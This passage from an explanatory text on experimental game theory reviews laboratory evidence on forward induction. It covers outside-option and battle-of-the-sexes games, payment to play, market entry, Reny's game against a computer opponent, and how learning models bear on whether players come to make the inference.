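Entering and playing B pays player 1 less than Out, so entry should again signal that player 1 will play T, and player 2 should accept a payoff of 3. But the equal split of 6 each is an obvious way to play the simultaneous game. If both players expect it, player 1 takes Out.

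The students played 50 rounds with changing partners. In each round, a random draw determined whether player 1 had the outside option or the pair went straight to the simultaneous game. The percentages in the last three rows of the table cover only the plays that reached that game.

| | With the option | Without the option |
|---|---|---|
| Number of plays | 1,883 | 1,817 |
| Player 1 took Out | 88% | |
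| Player 1 chose T | 57% | 11% |
| Player 2 chose L | 18% | 4% |
| Both chose the equal split | 38% | 86% |

The outcome that forward induction predicts occurred in only 29 of the 1,883 plays with an outside option. Player 2 chose L more often after player 1 entered than when player 1 had no outside option, but the effect was small and wasn't statistically significant in the first eight sessions alone.

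Player 2 had good reason to ignore the signal. Player 1 chose B after 43% of entries, although taking Out would have earned more money. Against this mix of T and B, L would have earned player 2 about 1.7 on average and R about 2.6. Entering and playing T earned player 1 only about 1.6 on average, compared with 7 from Out. Taking Out and replying with R were therefore both good responses to how the other player actually behaved.

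One explanation that Balkenborg and Nagel consider is fairness. If more than two in nine people in player 2's role would rather get nothing than accept 3 while player 1 gets 9, entering and playing T is worth less than 7 to player 1, even if everyone else chooses L. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes a split and the other either accepts it or leaves both with nothing. Balkenborg and Nagel cite an estimate from such experiments which implies that 40% to 70% of people would reject a split this unequal.

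But a full theory of fairness also predicts that some player 1s will enter and play B. If everyone understands that nobody can profit by entering to play T, entry becomes a sign that player 1 wants the equal split, so player 1s who care enough about fairness to prefer 6 each to 7 and 4 should enter and play B. Other experiments suggest that about 20% of people are this fair-minded, but player 1 entered and played B in only about 5% of plays. Balkenborg and Nagel think this is because the fair outcome requires four steps of reasoning, one more than forward induction.

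A simpler explanation is that player 1 treats L and R as equally likely. Entering and playing T then has an expected payoff of 4.5, so player 1 takes Out. A player 2 who treats T and B as equally likely chooses R. This explains the most common choices in the game with the option. But the same reasoning predicts that player 1 always takes Out in Evdokimov and Rustichini's game, where more than a third of choices were to enter and play T.

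The equal split is also the less risky equilibrium. In John Harsanyi and Reinhard Selten's theory of equilibrium selection, the less risky equilibrium is the one with the larger product of the two players' losses from deviating alone. The product is 6 × 6 = 36 for the equal split and 9 × 3 = 27 for the unequal one. In the battle of the sexes, the products for (T, L) and (B, R) are the same, so risk favours neither outcome. Entry may be more persuasive when the players have nothing else to help them coordinate.

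The next table compares the three experiments. Its second column gives the probability of L above which entering and playing T earns more on average than Out.

| Experiment | L needed for entry | Player 2 chose L | Player 1 entered and chose T | Player 1 took Out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooper and colleagues | 50% | 92% | 78% | 20% |
| Evdokimov and Rustichini | 70% | 78% | 36% | 62% |
| Balkenborg and Nagel | 78% | 18% | 7% | 88% |

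Strong rationalizability makes the same prediction in all three games, because player 1 is certain of L by the last round and the size of the margin doesn't matter. In the experiments, people entered less often when entering required more confidence. The comparison is only suggestive, because the experiments also differed in feedback, whether people switched roles, and whether an equal split was available.

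Schipper and Zhou suggest that Balkenborg and Nagel's data show the same pattern as Evdokimov and Rustichini's, in which player 1s are cautious and player 2s respond to entry. But the frequencies Schipper and Zhou give for player 2 match player 1's choices in Balkenborg and Nagel's tables. In Balkenborg and Nagel's data, player 2 rejected the forward-induction reply 82% of the time.

The contrast with the battle of the sexes may depend on how player 2 judges player 1's intentions. Balkenborg and Nagel point to an ultimatum game in which the proposer has only two options. People reject an 8–2 split more often if the proposer could have offered 5–5 than if the only alternative was 2–8. Similarly, player 1 looks greedy for going for 9 when both players could get 6, whereas in the battle of the sexes someone has to get the smaller share.

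### Paying to play

In a coordination game, people may get stuck in an equilibrium that is worse for everyone. Charging a fee to play can help. Someone who pays 2 presumably expects to earn more than 2, so the others can rule out equilibria that pay less. Brandts and colleagues describe a 1993 experiment by John Van Huyck and others in which people bid for the right to play such a game. The price rose so high that only the best equilibrium would cover it, and the players then chose that equilibrium.

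Cachon and Camerer (1996), in *Loss-Avoidance and Forward Induction in Experimental Coordination Games*, tested the forward-induction explanation by making the fee compulsory. Paying a compulsory fee reveals nothing about a player's intentions, so forward induction doesn't apply, but coordination still improved. Cachon and Camerer propose that people expect others to avoid strategies that always lose money. With a fee of 2, an equilibrium that pays 1 results in a loss of 1, while one that pays 3 still yields a gain of 1. Standard game theory treats a compulsory fee as irrelevant because it lowers every payoff by the same amount, which doesn't change how the payoffs compare.

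Loss avoidance doesn't fully explain the effects of an optional fee. In a harder game, where payoffs depended on the group's lowest effort, an optional fee helped players start coordinating on better equilibria, but the compulsory fee didn't. Choosing to pay seems to have given players additional information.

An ordinary outside-option experiment can't separate forward induction from loss avoidance. If player 2 thinks of the payoff of 2 from Out as money that player 1 already had, entering and playing B looks like a certain loss for player 1. Player 2 will then expect T with or without thinking about why player 1 entered.

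### When forward induction favours the second mover

In most of these experiments, forward induction and the first mover's advantage both favour player 1. Brandts and colleagues used a market-entry game in which the two favour different players.

An incumbent firm and a possible entrant each decide whether to compete in a market. A firm that competes alone earns 120, a firm that stays out earns 60, and if both compete, both earn 0. Before deciding, a firm may be able to pay half the cost of competing. If it then stays out, it earns only 30, so paying early makes sense only for a firm that plans to compete.

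In one treatment, only the incumbent could pay in advance. Forward induction then predicts that the incumbent pays and the entrant stays out. In the other, the entrant could also pay in advance, after seeing what the incumbent had done, and so had the last chance to signal. An incumbent who paid early may have hoped that the entrant wouldn't, but an entrant who pays anyway clearly intends to compete. Forward induction therefore predicts that the entrant takes the market, as in the money-burning games where the last player to make a sacrifice gets their preferred outcome.

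Thirty-six people took part in the first treatment and 72 in the second, and everyone played 25 periods with changing partners. When only incumbents could pay in advance, they held the market most of the time, even when they hadn't paid. When entrants could pay too, incumbents still ended up as the only firm three times as often as entrants did. Few people in either role paid in advance.

The main prediction failed, and a shared belief that the first mover should win explains the result better. Still, the advance payments affected whether people went on to compete. Participants seem to have partly understood the signal when they saw it, but few were confident enough to send it.

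According to Balkenborg and Nagel, forward induction predicted play well in some earlier experiments when subjects played the game in sequence, but poorly when subjects saw the same game as a payoff table. Kohlberg and Mertens's invariance condition requires the same solution in both cases. People may find it easier to ask why an opponent made a move if they see the opponent make it.

Forward induction also seems to predict play better when it requires less reasoning. Brandts and colleagues report that a 1995 experiment by Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt supported it in a very simple game, where it amounts to eliminating dominated strategies, but not in two games that were more demanding. They also list several experiments in which people failed to follow long chains of eliminations. These results cast more doubt on the five-round money-burning argument than on player 2's single inference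 in the outside-option game.

### Reny's game against a computer

In Reny's game, player 1 can stop and receive a guaranteed payoff of 3. If player 1 unexpectedly continues, forward induction predicts that player 2 will continue too, whereas backward induction predicts that player 2 will stop.

Ghosh, Heifetz and Verbrugge (2016), in *Do players reason by forward induction in dynamic perfect information games?*, had 50 students play this game as player 2 against a computer. Each student played six games eight times each. The games were shown as a marble falling through trapdoors that the two players controlled, and the layout changed from round to round so that the students would think about each game afresh. Students earned 10 euros plus 4 cents per marble won.

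The researchers told the students that, in every game, the computer played a best reply to some plan it attributed to them, and that it didn't learn from earlier games. This should have made forward induction easier, because it ruled out mistakes by the computer. A computer that continued at the first move of Reny's game had to continue again if the student gave it the chance, because continuing and then stopping is never a best reply.

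Ghosh and colleagues compared students' play against a computer in Reny's game and in a centipede game that swaps the computer's payoffs from stopping at its first and second turns. Under forward induction, the student should continue in Reny's game and stop in the centipede game. Of the 50 students, 42 continued at least as often in Reny's game as in the centipede game, which at first sight suggests that they understood this reasoning.

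A second comparison undermines this interpretation. The students also played a shortened version of Reny's game that began with their own first move. The computer had given up nothing in this version, so both forward and backward induction predict that the student stops. If the students were drawing conclusions from the computer's sacrifice, they should have continued more often in the full game. Only six did, two of them much more often and four slightly, while 24 continued more often in the shortened game.

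Ghosh and colleagues think that most students looked only at the payoffs still ahead. At its second turn, the computer could stop, which gave it 2 in Reny's game and 3 in the centipede, or continue and risk ending up with less in the hope of getting 4. Students may have expected it to continue in Reny's game and stop in the centipede, and several of their written comments described this kind of calculation. One student, however, reported taking more risks whenever the computer seemed not to expect sensible play, which is close to forward induction.

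Few students made the inference, even though this experiment tested it under favourable conditions. The small payments may have given them little reason to think hard, and people may reason differently about a computer than about another person. The inference is also harder than the one in the outside-option game, because the student must accept that the computer expected the student to choose foolishly at the end.

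These results don't mean that people use backward induction instead. Backward induction predicts that students stop in both Reny's game and its shortened version, but many continued. Larger rewards don't guarantee that people use it either. *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction* (Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues, 2026) finds systematic errors among contestants playing for high stakes, although choices improved over the years examined.

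### Learning from what others know

Signalling games require a further inference, from a person's action to the information behind it. People often fail to make this kind of inference. In the acquiring-a-company game, for example, a buyer bids for a firm whose value only the seller knows. Suppose the firm's value to the seller is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, and the firm is worth 1.5 times as much to the buyer. A bid of 60 succeeds only if the seller's value is below 60, so the seller's value averages 30 when the bid succeeds. The firm is then worth 45 to the buyer on average, 15 less than the bid.

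Economists call people "cursed" if they underestimate how much others' actions depend on private information. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) re-examines experiments on this game, on auctions and on betting. Its theory combines this bias with step-by-step elimination and an assumption of caution, and explains the typical errors without requiring that players correctly predict each other's behaviour. The theory is meant especially for people new to a game, and the experiments show the bias in the first rounds of play.

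These aren't tests of forward induction, because the bidder has to imagine the seller's acceptance before it happens. In the beer-quiche game, the receiver sees the sender's breakfast before replying, which may make it easier to notice what the breakfast implies about the sender's type. But a receiver who ignores that link would respond to beer and quiche in the same way, and the intuitive criterion wouldn't describe the receiver's behaviour even if the sender reasoned perfectly.

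### Whether experience can teach forward induction

People who don't work out the meaning of a move might still learn it from experience. In the outside-option game, player 2 could notice that people who enter usually play T. But this requires enough people to enter and those who do to usually play T.

Clark and colleagues show that neither condition has to hold when rational people learn by playing. A person may experiment with a dominated strategy to find out how opponents behave. People may also have too little data to rule out a strategy their opponents never use.

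In the outside-option game, a player 1 who enters in order to learn can send the wrong signal. Suppose player 1 will play many times and thinks player 2 chooses L with a probability of only 10%, but wants to know whether L is more common. Player 1 can find out only by entering. Playing either T or B then reveals player 2's choice, but the expected payoff is 0.3 from T and 0.9 from B. Experimenting with B has the higher expected payoff whenever player 1 thinks the probability of L is below 1/4.

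In a single game, no rational player 1 would enter and play B. A patient player 1 might still do it, because if she discovered that L is common, she could earn 3 in every later game. If most entries are experiments of this kind, player 2 learns to expect B and reply with R. Players 1 who experiment then find that they do better by staying out.

What players observe can change this. Suppose that both players write down their full strategies and then see each other's. The payoff table is the same, but a player 1 who chose Out would still learn whether player 2 had planned L or R, and so would have no reason to experiment with B. Clark and colleagues find that playing the tree is equivalent to playing the table only if the players receive the same information about others' strategies in both.

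The experiments differed widely in how much feedback they gave participants. Evdokimov and Rustichini gave player 1 no feedback about player 2, so player 1 could not learn that player 2 chose L 78% of the time. Balkenborg and Nagel told participants in nine of their 13 sessions what had happened in every pair. Player 1 still took Out most of the time in those sessions, and the researchers found no significant difference between them and the others.

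Participants in Balkenborg and Nagel's experiment learned from what they saw. After the 50 rounds, they submitted complete strategies for five more. In sessions where player 1 had more often entered and played T, player 2 was more willing to choose L afterwards (rank correlation 0.63). This pattern looks more like a response to experience than a deduction from player 1's payoffs, which were the same in every session. However, L never became common enough to make entering worthwhile.

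Players who follow simple learning rules can stop changing their choices before they reach the forward-induction outcome. In fictitious play, each player chooses a best reply to the frequencies of the opponent's past choices, starting from some imaginary observations. If player 1 starts with equal numbers of imaginary observations of L and R in the outside-option game, player 1 takes Out, as a level-1 player does. Player 1 then gets no new evidence about player 2 and has no reason to change.

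Balkenborg and Nagel show how the same rule leads to the equal split when there is no outside option. Suppose each player starts with m imaginary observations of each of the opponent's choices. Player 1 begins with T, since 9 is more than 6, and player 2 begins with R, since 6 is more than 3. Player 1 switches away from T after m/2 rounds of seeing R, while player 2 would need m rounds of seeing T to switch to L. Player 1 therefore switches first, and they settle on 6 each.

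Competition between strategies may not eliminate R either. Brandts and colleagues study processes in which strategies that earn more become more common, and show that outcomes excluded by iterated elimination can persist in their entry game. This can also happen in the outside-option game because R earns less than L only if some people enter and play T. If everyone takes Out, people who plan R earn as much as those who plan L, so the threat of R can survive.

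Random experimentation could eventually end this stalemate. Balkenborg and Nagel note that in many models with such experimentation, play reaches the forward-induction outcome in the very long run, because it is the only equilibrium in which each player would strictly lose by changing strategy. But they report that a small steady inflow of other strategies can make Out stable. A prediction for the very long run is also of little use for predicting play in the 50 rounds of a laboratory session.

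Learning models give more support to forward induction in signalling games. In Fudenberg and He's model, patient senders try unfamiliar messages to see how receivers respond. Suppose that both types usually have quiche in the version of the beer-quiche game where a wimp who has beer and avoids a fight gets 4. If the receiver doesn't fight, a sender of either type gains 1 by trying beer. If the receiver does fight, a surly sender loses 1 and a wimp loses 3. Surly senders therefore have more reason to try beer than wimps with the same expectations and patience.

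Surly senders have less to lose by trying beer than wimps do, so receivers who later learn the sender's type will see each surly sender choose beer at least as often as each wimp. Since 90% of senders are surly, receivers learn not to fight after beer, and surly senders learn that beer is worth choosing. Receivers can learn this without working out what the message means. In the outside-option game, by contrast, a pessimistic player 1 who enters loses least by playing B, so player 2 learns to expect B, the opposite of what forward induction predicts.
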